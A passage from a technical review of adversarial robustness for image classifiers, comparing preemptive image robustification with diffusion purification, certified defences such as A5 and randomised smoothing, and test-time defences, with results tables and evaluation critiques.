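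Tang and Bharati (2026), in *PREEMPT*, tested four methods that protect pictures against AI editing by adding perturbations with a budget of 12/255. They found that ordinary handling did little to weaken the protection. PhotoGuard, for example, lowered a measure of similarity to the original by 0.10 before any handling. After compression, blurring, cropping, flipping or changes in brightness and contrast, the protected images still scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower than unprotected images handled the same way.

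Deliberate removal of the protection is a greater threat. *CAT* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to purify protected images before using them to customise an image generator. One adapts DiffPure, and another adjusts each image until the generator's encoder and decoder can reproduce it accurately. The paper's own attack trains small additions to the encoder and decoder and leaves the images unchanged. It substantially weakened the protection methods tested.

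These protections, like Fawkes and LowKey, are meant to make a model fail, which is the opposite of what robustification aims to do. The person running the model therefore wants to remove them and can retrain the model. With a robustified image, only the attacker in the middle wants to remove the protection, and they can purify the image but can't retrain the service's model. Results on purification are therefore relevant to preemption, but results on retraining mostly aren't.

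### The tests that are still missing

*Adversarial Attacks for Good* grades tests of protective changes by whether the image stays as released, undergoes ordinary handling, or faces someone trying to defeat the protection. Most evidence on the methods it surveys comes from the first two kinds of test or from weak versions of the third. The tests of preemptive robustification by Moon and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are of the third kind, but neither set covers all the likely attacks.

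Reusing an old attack is not enough to test a new defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) criticises a purification paper for testing an improved defence only against the attack that had broken its predecessor. Preemptive Reversion could become a similarly inadequate test if designers only ensure that a second application of their method differs from the first.

A sufficient evaluation would include:

- Strong attacks around the protected image, with many restarts, several losses and at least one method without gradients. Separate results for each attack would help to reveal hidden gradients.
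- Reconstruction and reversion of the full-strength defence, followed by a strong attack. The results should give robust accuracy for several limits on the distance from both the protected copy and the original, so that a wrong label just outside one limit doesn't disappear from the record.
- An attacker who has the protective software but not the original. This attacker could protect thousands of other photographs and train a network on the before-and-after pairs to undo the change.
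- An attacker with a list of likely surrogates, who tries each one and also combines them.
- Compression, resizing and purification between the protection and the attack, with robust accuracy measured afterwards. The same handling of unprotected images would show how much of the result comes from the protection.
- A combined score that counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack allowed under the same budget.

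## What can be certified before and after an attack

Even if every known attack on an image fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate proves that, for one image and one classifier, no change within a given attack budget can alter the label. Defenders can certify robustified images and some kinds of purifier, but the proofs use different norms and cover different sets of images.

### What a certificate covers

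For the two-pixel classifier, a short calculation provides a certificate. The robustified B is (1.0, 0.8). After an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, x₁ is at least 0.9 and x₂ is at most 0.9, so the score is at least 3 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 0.95 = 0.05. Because the score stays positive, the attack cannot change the label.

The same arithmetic also certifies image C once an owner has reinforced its wrong label, but that certificate proves only that the label will stay wrong. Nobody has checked the true label of a newly uploaded photograph, so its certificate can show that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Certified accuracy avoids this problem because testers measure it on images with known labels.

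A certificate covers every image within the budget, so it holds however much the attacker knows. It no longer applies if the attacker exceeds the budget or the service switches to another classifier. An image without a certificate may or may not be safe. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which always determine whether a successful attack exists, from conservative ones, which may fail to certify a safe image. At the time, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal values, so larger networks needed conservative methods.

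Before the image leaves the phone, its owner can compute a certificate that covers every image within ε of the robustified copy. A service can certify a ball around the image it receives. If the attacker moved the image by less than the ball's radius, the unattacked image is also inside the ball and gets the same label. The service can therefore confirm, without seeing the clean image, that an attack of that size did not change the label.

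### Bounding a network's scores

Frosio and Kautz call their preemptive method A5, short for "Adversarial Augmentation Against Adversarial Attacks". It relies on bound propagation, which extends the arithmetic for two pixels to a neural network. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each pixel value, such as 112 to 128 for a value of 120 and a budget of 8 levels. At each layer, it calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take, given the ranges from the layer before. The last layer gives a range for each class's score, and no attack within the budget can push a score outside its range.

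These ranges are often far too wide, because the method ignores that neurons depend on the same pixels. Suppose a pixel can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

Linear bounds keep track of such connections by enclosing each neuron's output between two linear functions of the input, so terms with the same pixel can cancel. In this example, both functions are zero. Many networks also contain neurons that replace negative values with zero, and the method encloses each of their outputs between two straight lines. If the neuron's input lies between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 over that range. At an input of 0, the line gives 0.75 although the neuron outputs 0, and such gaps add up over many layers.

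Frosio and Kautz note that CROWN, a method based on linear bounds, is often tighter than interval arithmetic but too slow for large networks. They use a compromise, CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the final scores. CROWN-IBP can also train classifiers by lowering the worst loss that the bounds allow, which produces networks with much tighter bounds than ordinary ones.

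### A margin with three classes

For each wrong class j, A5 computes a margin:

mⱼ = lower bound of the true class's score − upper bound of class j's score.

If every margin is positive, the true class scores highest under every attack within the budget. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses the same rule, certifying an image only if the lower bounds on all its margins are positive.

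Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, the photograph shows a cat, and bound propagation gives these ranges:

| Score under attack | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | −1.5 to 0.2 |
| Robustified image | 2.0 to 3.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 | −1.8 to 0.0 |

For the original image, the margin over "dog" is 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the margin over "lorry" is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because one margin is negative, the label "cat" cannot be certified. The image may still be safe, since the lowest "cat" score and the highest "dog" score may not occur for the same image. For the robustified image, the margins are 0.6 and 2.0. Both are positive, so the label "cat" is certified.

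A5 combines the margins into one quantity that a gradient search can lower, the worst-case cross-entropy:

E = log(1 + Σ e^(−mⱼ)), with the sum over the wrong classes.

The upper bound on the cross-entropy loss is 1.30 for the original image and 0.52 for the robustified image. Under any attack, the probability of "cat" is therefore at least 27 per cent for the original and at least 59 per cent for the robustified image.

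To robustify an image, A5 computes E for the current version, finds the gradient of E with respect to the protective change, and adjusts the change to lower E. An S-shaped function keeps the change to each pixel within δ. The procedure resembles Moon and colleagues' bi-level search but uses a calculated bound, E, in place of the inner attack. E is never lower than the worst loss within the budget, so an image with E below 0.693 is certain to be robust. PGD can't give this guarantee because the loss it finds is at or below the worst one.

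### Four versions of A5

The offline version optimises each image separately and uses its true label. Frosio and Kautz regard it as a theoretical baseline because it is too slow for practical use. The second version is their robustifier network, trained to lower the average E over many images while the classifier stays fixed. The third version starts from that robustifier and trains it together with the classifier.

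The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for an L-infinity attack budget of 8/255, converted from error rates to accuracy in per cent.

| Version | Defence budget | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 45.40 | 33.66 | 32.89 |
| Offline, with the true label | 8/255 | 47.64 | 40.76 | 40.42 |
| Offline, with the true label | 32/255 | 51.94 | 49.14 | 49.06 |
| Robustifier | 8/255 | 46.76 | 38.62 | 38.07 |
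| Robustifier | 32/255 | 48.30 | 43.09 | 42.57 |
| Joint training | 8/255 | 49.26 | 43.37 | 40.51 |
| Joint training | 32/255 | 64.74 | 62.87 | 57.24 |

The original paper reports its results as certified error, which was 67.11 per cent without protection. The robustifier reduced it to 61.93 per cent at a defence budget of 8/255 and 57.43 per cent at 32/255. Joint training lowered it further, to 42.76 per cent at 32/255. The best joint result came from training against attacks of 4/255, half the size used in the test.

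For the offline version and the robustifier, certified accuracy is within 0.6 points of accuracy under AutoAttack, so nearly all the images they classify correctly under the attack are also certified. But these classifiers mislabel about half of untouched images. Moon and colleagues' method had 81.70 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with both budgets at 8/255, more than twice the robustifier's 38.62 per cent. It did better because it used a much more accurate classifier, for which nobody had a useful bound.

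The largest gains depend on a defence budget four times the attack budget. At 32/255, the robustifier can raise a pixel from 120 to 152, and the certificate then covers values from 144 to 160. That range excludes the original value and every value an attacker could have reached from it. With equal budgets, the certified ball always includes the original image, and the robustifier's gain is 5.2 points. Other certified classifiers come close to the resulting accuracy without changing the image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists two with 35.3 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the leading methods at this budget instead use Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast a network's scores can change.

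A5 also needs a classifier that is already somewhat robust. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Frosio and Kautz tried the offline version on an ordinarily trained classifier with an attack budget of 0.1. Certified accuracy stayed at zero even when the defence could change every pixel by up to 0.4, or 40 per cent of its range. Joint training starting from that classifier also failed, with an error of 88.66 per cent, about the same as guessing one digit for every image. With a classifier trained for certification, and attack and defence budgets both at 0.3, the robustifier raised certified accuracy from 90.0 to 98.0 per cent.

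The datasets are small, and the gains shrank on the hardest of them. On Tiny ImageNet, with an attack budget of 1/255 and a defence budget of 16/255, joint training raised certified accuracy from 15.2 to 21.5 per cent. The offline version reached 74.9 per cent, but it was given the true labels and added patterns specific to each class, so most of its advantage probably came from encoding the correct label in the image.

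The fourth version redesigns the 62 printed characters described earlier, and was tested with an attack budget of 0.1, about 25 levels. With a classifier already trained for certification, changing only the characters' shapes raised certified accuracy from 86.2 to 88.2 per cent. Training the classifier further along with the shapes raised it to 95.8 per cent. Clean accuracy with both changes was 99.3 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for an ordinary classifier without certificates. Each certificate applies to one simulated photograph of a character, so 95.8 per cent is an average over random viewing conditions, not a guarantee about the printed object.

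### Certifying a majority vote

Bound propagation works through every layer of a network, and its bounds become too loose on large ones. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a sealed box and relies only on its majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ. If the probability of the most common label is at least p, with p above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

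R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in the L2 norm can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.95 it is 1.645, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.82.

The proof asks how much damage a shift could do to any classifier with the same p. The noisy copies of the attacked image have the same bell-shaped spread as before, but around a centre that has moved by a distance d. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, placed so that it gives exactly p before the attack. After the shift, its probability for the original label is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), and every other classifier does at least as well. For p = 0.95 and σ = 0.5:

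| Length of the attack, L2 | Guaranteed share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 74% |
| 0.75 | 56% |
| 0.82 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 36% |

The label does not change while its share stays above half. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from p alone, because some classifier with the same p changes its label just beyond R.

For a neural network, p has to be estimated by sampling. If 9,600 of 10,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", p is unlikely to be exactly 0.96, so the method uses a lower limit that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence, here about 0.954. With σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius from 0.88 to 0.84. Even when every copy gets the same label, the certified radius at the same confidence level is at most 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and 3.8σ with 100,000. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

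The confidence level limits false certificates to at most one in 1,000 attempts on average. A service can still mislabel an image that has a valid certificate, because the certificate applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies and the service may use as few as ten. Near the edge of the certified ball, the right label may have only slightly more than half of the ideal vote, so a small sample can easily give the wrong majority. Cohen and colleagues therefore provide a prediction procedure that can abstain when the vote is too close.

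An L2 radius of 0.82 is also small compared with the usual L-infinity budgets. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by 3.8/255. Covering every attack at 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, and covering every attack at 4/255 on ImageNet would require 6.1.

### Denoising before the vote

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so p is low and smoothing certifies little. The first remedy was to train the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead places a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The proof still holds because it applies to any function that labels the noisy copies, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

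This pipeline resembles purification, but its denoiser has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's perturbation. A poor denoiser can therefore lower p and shrink the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false.

Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to restore the original pixels and others to preserve the classifier's label. The label-preserving denoisers gave better certificates on CIFAR-10. When the researchers had no access to the classifier's gradients, they trained the denoisers on surrogate classifiers. At an L2 radius of 0.5, an ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 4 per cent without a denoiser, 31 per cent with one trained on surrogates and 33 per cent with one trained on the classifier itself. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to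 the underlying networks.

Better denoisers soon became available. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used existing diffusion models as denoisers. These models expect a faded image as well as a noisy one, so the researchers match the two kinds of noise with

σ² = (1 − α) / α,

where α is the fading factor from DiffPure's first step. They fade the noisy copy to match, run the denoising network once, and classify its best estimate of the clean image. With models that other researchers had already trained, they certified 71.1 per cent of ImageNet pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5. The best earlier result they list was 57 per cent.

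A single denoising step beat the full chain of random steps. It gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, while the chain adds sharp details that may belong to a different object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors accumulate over the steps. A deterministic chain avoids the added randomness and did better than one step, raising accuracy on denoised images from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and σ = 1.0 on the diffusion model's scale. But it runs the diffusion network 35 times per copy, and a certificate needs thousands of copies.

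Certification is slow even with one denoising step. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, so certifying one image with 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

### Why DiffPure has no certificate

DiffPure usually purifies and classifies an image only once. Estimating p takes many repetitions, so a single run gives no certified radius. DiffPure's published robustness figures come from testing it against attacks, and Carlini and colleagues describe them as empirical and separate from their own guarantee.

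The long denoising chain doesn't rule out a proof, because the theorem also covers classifiers with random components. A service could run DiffPure 100,000 times on one image and certify the majority vote. This would take about 12 days at the 10.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image that Nie and colleagues measured.

The resulting certificate would also be too small for the attacks in DiffPure's main tests. At DiffPure's usual stopping time of 0.1, the noise corresponds to σ = 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. Even if all 100,000 runs agreed, the radius would be 0.65, but covering an attack of 8/255 requires 1.74. More noise would allow a larger radius but destroy more of the picture.

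Purifiers that use the received image again during denoising, such as GDMP and FreqPure, also violate the proof's requirement that the classifier and denoiser receive only the noisy copy. Reusing the received image gives the attacker's change a second way to affect the result, which the formula does not account for.

The method in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from pure noise and guides the denoising towards the received image over several steps, with fresh noise each time it uses the image. It then adds up the attacker's possible influence over all the steps using differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy answer reveals about its input. By this measure, using the image twice with σ = 0.5 gives the attacker as much influence as using it once with σ = 0.35. Guided denoising can therefore have a certificate, but each extra use of the image reduces the certified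 radius unless the defender adds more noise.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Standard smoothing uses the same noise level σ for every image, although some images tolerate much more noise than others. If σ depended freely on the image, an attacker could change σ along with the label, and the proof would fail. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ may vary between images as long as it is constant within the certified ball around each one. They use a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that choice. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and each network is allowed half of the total 0.1 per cent chance of error.

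The table compares certified accuracy in per cent at several L2 radii.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 43 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Salman and colleagues, 2020 | 41 | 33 | 14 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 65.5 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 45.3 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |

The figures from 2022 are higher throughout, but they use the best of three noise levels for each radius, and the CIFAR-10 figure also includes further training of the classifier. A service has to choose a noise level before it knows how large an attack will be. With σ = 0.25, Carlini and colleagues' method certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0, and with σ = 1.0 its clean accuracy on ImageNet drops to 60.0 per cent. Sun and colleagues cover the whole range with one system that keeps 74.0 per cent clean accuracy.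 But in their own tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more ImageNet pictures than their system at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so on ImageNet their system helps mainly at larger radii.

Lipschitz methods avoid sampling. If the gap between two class scores can change by at most K per unit of L2 distance, a lead of m certifies a radius of m/K. With a lead of 0.6 and K = 2, the radius is 0.3. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, points out that such a certificate requires only one run of the network. Finding a small enough K is difficult. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid K, but usually one so large that the radius is too small to be useful.

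*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network from operations that never stretch the distance between two inputs, so the network as a whole doesn't stretch it either. The largest CIFAR-10 model has 92.7 per cent clean accuracy and 55.8 per cent certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 108/255, or about 0.42. On ImageNet, a model with two billion parameters certifies 22.4 per cent of pictures at a radius of 1.0. This is eight points more than the earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison, but less than half of what diffusion-based smoothing certified in 2022. Unlike smoothing, however, LipNeXt gives a deterministic guarantee and needs no repeated runs.

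*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10, with certified accuracy of 84.3 per cent at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at 3.0, and certification nearly ten times as fast. The method replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. The results are proofs only to the extent that the approximation's error is also bounded. The new figures deserve particular scrutiny because the certified accuracy of the next-best earlier method in the paper's comparison fell from 69.8 to 29.2 per cent over the same range of radii.

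### Smoothing a robustified image

Moon and colleagues combined preemption with randomised smoothing a year before A5 appeared. Their search is the same as before, except that the inner attack targets the smoothed classifier. They estimate this classifier's probabilities by averaging over five noisy copies of the image. They then certify the robustified image in the usual way, using 100,000 noisy copies.

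| Test, with both L2 budgets equal | σ | Clean, original | Clean, robustified | Certified, original | Certified, robustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.25 | 82.84 | 84.72 | 55.58 | 77.95 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 1.0 | 47.02 | 52.66 | 12.68 | 27.89 |

Preemption helps here by raising p. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.977. An image with p = 0.90 has a radius of only 0.32, but if a protective change raises p to 0.98, the radius becomes 0.51.

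Cohen and colleagues' formula limits this gain, because it implies that moving an image by some distance can increase its radius by at most that distance. With both budgets at 0.5, a robustified image can reach a radius of 0.5 only if the smoothed classifier already gave the original the right label. Even a perfect search could therefore have certified no more than 82.84 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, and the search used certified 77.95 per cent. On ImageNet, where the noise was stronger and p had to be at least 0.9987, the search fell much further short, certifying 27.89 per cent against a limit of 47.02 per cent.

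These results conflict with the claim in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* that A5 is the first certified preemptive defence. The claim is too broad, because Moon and colleagues had already published certified accuracies for robustified images. A5 does appear to have been the first to optimise the certified bound itself. Moon and colleagues optimise the image only to withstand an attack, then compute the certificate with a separate procedure. A5 also works in the L-infinity norm, and its certificates carry no chance of error.

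### The guarantees side by side

The table compares certificates for CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent. The certified ball is the set of images the guarantee covers.

| Method | Attack budget | Defence budget | Centre of the ball | Confidence | Computation per certificate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5, robustifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | 8/255 | Robustified image | Certain | One bound calculation | 38.1 |
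| A5, joint training | L-infinity, 8/255 | 32/255 | Robustified image | Certain | One bound calculation | 57.2 |
| Moon and colleagues, smoothed | L2, 0.5 | L2, 0.5 | Robustified image | High, level not stated | 100,000 runs, after the search | 78.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues | L2, 0.5 | None | Original image | High, set by the user | 100,000 runs, about 2 minutes | 65.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | L2, 0.5 | None | Original image | 99.9% | 10,000 samples, about 23 seconds | 45.3 |
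| Hu and colleagues | L2, 0.42 | None | Original image | Certain | One run | 55.8 |

The accuracies in the last column can't be ranked against each other because the two norms allow different attacks. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 who changes every value equally can change each by much less than 8/255, but one who changes a single value can change it by 0.5, far more than a certificate at 8/255 covers.

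Moving the centre of the ball makes the owner more dependent on the service. Ordinary preemption works without the service's help, but a certificate applies only to the exact classifier in the proof. For A5, the service has to run a network with tight bounds. For Moon and colleagues' certificates, it has to classify noisy copies of each image and take a majority vote. An owner who doesn't know which classifier a service runs can still robustify a photograph but cannot certify it.

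## Direct comparisons, and using both defences together

Most comparisons of preemption and purification simultaneously vary when the image is changed, how much it is changed and how the change is computed. A few test-time defences come closer to isolating the effect of timing, because the service applies almost the same protective step as an image's owner would, but after the attack.

### Raising confidence after the attack

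Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, add a short procedure in front of an existing classifier. It needs no training:

1. Record the label c(x′) that the classifier gives to the received image x′.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label, and move every pixel value by α in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Repeat step 2 once, then classify the result.

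This is an unadversarial change that the service computes instead of the owner. In most of the tests the step size α was 0.15, so two steps could change a pixel's value by up to 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels. Nobody looks at the altered image, so the change can be much larger than an owner would accept.

The weak point is the label in step 1, which an attack may already have changed. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier in the tests labels 88.25 per cent of untouched images correctly, but only 60.53 per cent after AutoAttack at 8/255. The service would therefore strengthen the attacker's label for more than a quarter of the images.

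Even so, Alfarra and colleagues found that the same classifier kept 79.21 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack with the procedure in place. The average gain across five CIFAR-10 classifiers was about 19 percentage points, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

Croce and colleagues explain that the gain was an illusion because making a classifier more confident in its decision does not change the decision. The defended classifier therefore has the same boundaries between classes as the original. Large steps can carry an image across a boundary, but this is rare, so an image that fools the original classifier will almost always fool the defended one. The procedure does make the loss nearly flat, because the classifier is now confident almost everywhere. This leaves PGD little slope to follow, and the scores Square Attack relies on barely change.

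They tested this with two attacks that don't depend on the defended classifier's scores. The first ran AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD on the undefended classifier and transferred the resulting images to the defended one. The second, RayS, sends images to the service and receives only the predicted labels. The figures are percentage accuracy for the same CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Test | Classifier alone | With the anti-adversary step |
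|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, run directly on each system | 60.53 | 79.21 |
| Self-adjusting PGD, computed on the bare classifier | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| RayS, up to 10,000 queries | 66.6 | 66.6 |

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any perturbation that fools the base classifier also fools the defended one. They consider an attacker who knows enough to exploit this the least realistic case, since many commercial services reveal only their predictions. The defence helped against attackers who search using the service's scores. After one such attack with 10,000 queries, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 4.8 per cent accuracy without the defence and 72.7 per cent with it.

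Their theorem describes the same effect for an attack that tries one direction at a time and keeps any change that raises the loss. If the defence cancels 90 per cent of each move, the attacker sees only a tenth of the progress and needs about ten times as many queries when the loss is close to linear. If the defence cancels all of it, the attack makes no progress. But the image has still moved, and an attacker who checks only the label can tell when it crosses the decision boundary. RayS did this with the same number of queries, 10,000.

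An owner who applies the same kind of step before the attack gets a small gain. Wang and colleagues computed unadversarial changes on one network and found that they raised a different classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0 to 77.1 per cent. The two experiments used different classifiers, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the owner's change was limited to 8 levels, while the service's change of up to 77 levels gave no gain once the attacker stopped relying on scores.

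### Attacking every class at once

A service can avoid committing itself to the received label. Hedge Defense, from Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, starts at a random point within 8/255 of the received image and takes 20 PGD steps that raise the sum of the losses for all the classes:

maximise Σₖ −log pₖ(x″), subject to ‖x″ − x′‖ ≤ 8/255,

where pₖ is the probability of class k. The idea is that adversarial training flattens the loss around the true class, while the loss for a wrong class remains steep. An attack on all the classes should therefore damage the wrong label more than the right one.

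The sum is smallest when every class is equally probable, so raising it moves the image towards some confident prediction. With only two classes, the sum is 1.39 when both have probability 0.5 and 2.41 when either has 0.9. In this case, small steps that raise the sum from the received image can only increase the lead of the class already ahead, as the anti-adversary step does. Any correction of a wrong prediction has to come from the random start, a large step, or the way several classes interact.

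Altering an attacked image can correct its classification, because many attacks stop as soon as they cross a decision boundary. Square Attack, for example, reduced one strong CIFAR-10 classifier to 71.76 per cent accuracy. Adding random noise to the attacked images raised this to 77.58 per cent, and Hedge Defense raised it to 83.30 per cent. PGD goes further past the boundary, and the gains against it were smaller. Accuracy was 69.16 per cent on the attacked images, 69.34 per cent with random noise and 71.43 per cent with Hedge Defense. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as robust only if it survived all nine of their attacks, Hedge Defense raised accuracy from 66.15 to 68.61 per cent. It did not help an ordinarily trained network, whose accuracy stayed at zero under PGD.

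The attacks in those tests mostly targeted the classifier alone. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the classifier together with a five-step version of Hedge Defense, using BPDA for the gradient and averaging four random runs. They then tested the resulting images against the full 20-step version. Adding the defence lowered one classifier's robust accuracy from 63.0 to 61.0 per cent, left a second at 59.2 per cent and raised a third from 45.0 to 45.2 per cent.

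The service's purification step fails here because the attacker can run it in advance and choose an image that it handles incorrectly. An attacker can also run the owner's protective step, but the owner has already applied it to a clean image, so the attacker cannot choose its input. Acting earlier gives the owner this advantage only while the attacker has to keep the altered image close to the protected copy.

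### Sharpening before or after

Sharpening allows an exact comparison of timing. Liang and Pun use it before the attack, and note that other researchers had already used it afterwards. Let η be the attacker's perturbation, K the sharpening kernel and α its strength. If no pixel reaches black or white, the classifier receives

x + α(K ∗ x) + η

when the owner sharpens first, and

x + α(K ∗ x) + η + α(K ∗ η)

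when the service sharpens last. The picture's own detail is equally strong in both, but late sharpening also strengthens the attack. Suppose the attack adds one-pixel stripes of plus and minus 8 levels. At α = 0.1, sharpening afterwards increases them to 17.6 levels, while sharpening beforehand leaves them at 8.

An attacker can choose a different η in each case, so the formula doesn't predict how many images would survive. But it shows that the same operation, with the same settings, can help the defender before an attack and hurt the defender after it.

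### One test with both defences

Wang and colleagues compared preemption and purification directly. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The CIFAR-10 results are for AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | ImageNet, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| Moon and colleagues | 81.4 | – |
| Fast Preemption | 86.5 | 67.4 |
| Fast Preemption and DiffPure together | 89.1 | – |

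On CIFAR-10, both preemptive methods beat the purifier, and the combination did best. On ImageNet, DiffPure was 12 points ahead of Fast Preemption. The attack's norm is a likely reason for this reversal. DiffPure adds the same noise whatever norm the attacker uses, but the protective changes come from a robust classifier, and such classifiers are usually trained against L-infinity attacks. In Li and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained classifier also lost far more accuracy than DiffPure when the attack switched to L2.

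Each test used 1,000 images. That seems enough for differences of this size, since one classifier had 71.4 per cent robust accuracy on the sample and 71.07 per cent on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The method used to compute the attack matters much more than the sample size.

### Was the attack computed through the purifier?

Wang and colleagues write that they passed every input, original or attacked, through DiffPure and then gave the result to an adversarially trained classifier. They don't describe including DiffPure when computing the AutoAttack attacks. They also ran a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 random runs, but averaging strengthens an attack against a purifier only if each run includes the purifier.

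Even if the "adaptive" attack in the 2026 revision included the purifier, it would not reliably measure the purifier's robustness, because it relies on BPDA, which greatly overestimated DiffPure's robustness in Lee and Kim's tests. The purifier's scores in both versions are best read as results against an attacker who doesn't use the purifier's gradient.

Croce and colleagues showed how much this can matter for a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Besides Hedge Defense, they tested AID-purifier, which adjusts an image until a second network no longer detects an attack. They also tested a reversal method that adjusts an image until the network represents differently cropped or recoloured copies of it similarly. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

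| Defence | Classifier alone | Attack computed on the classifier | Attack computed with the defence in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| Reversal method | 59.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| Hedge Defense | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |

All three defences appeared to add between 3 and 7 points of accuracy when the attacker ignored them, but lowered accuracy when the attacker took them into account. Attacking only the bare classifier therefore can't show whether a purifier helps.

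AutoAttack has a further drawback when testers transfer its results. By default, it returns the original image if the attack fails or the classifier was already wrong. For a classifier with 93.5 per cent clean accuracy and 71.4 per cent robust accuracy, like one that Wang and colleagues tested, it would return about 22 attacked images in every 100 and leave the other 78 untouched. If testers gave that output to a purifier, most of the purifier's score would come from clean images.

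Croce and colleagues measured the effect on SODEF. Accuracy was 60.9 per cent when they transferred AutoAttack's output, but 52.2 per cent when they transferred strong perturbations for every image, including those that had failed to fool the original classifier. They advise testers to transfer these failed attempts as well, because an image just short of a boundary before the defence may be over it afterwards. Wang and colleagues don't say how they handled failed attacks, so DiffPure's 78.1 per cent may be inflated in this way too.

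### What the ranking means

If the attacker ignored the purifier, the CIFAR-10 results are a reasonable guide, for the classifiers tested, to how the two defences compare when the attacker doesn't know about either. The conditions should favour DiffPure, though. A grey-box attacker who runs AutoAttack on a protected image has the correct gradient of the system under attack, because the service runs the classifier unchanged, but the same attacker has the wrong gradient for DiffPure. DiffPure still came last on CIFAR-10.

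The choice of classifier probably lowered purification's accuracy. When Nie and colleagues purified images that had fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent, compared with 86.5 for Fast Preemption. In both tests, the attacker ignored the defence. Attacks on an ordinary network look like unstructured noise, which a purifier removes easily. On adversarially trained networks, effective perturbations follow the shape of the object, as Wang and colleagues show for a picture of a car. Purifiers tend to keep changes that look like natural features, so they would remove less of such an attack.

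Preemption needs an adversarially trained classifier, while DiffPure may do better with an ordinary one when the attacker doesn't account for its purification step. Testing both defences with the same classifier therefore suits only one of them. A more useful comparison would pair each defence with the classifier that works best with it and report the accuracy of the whole system.

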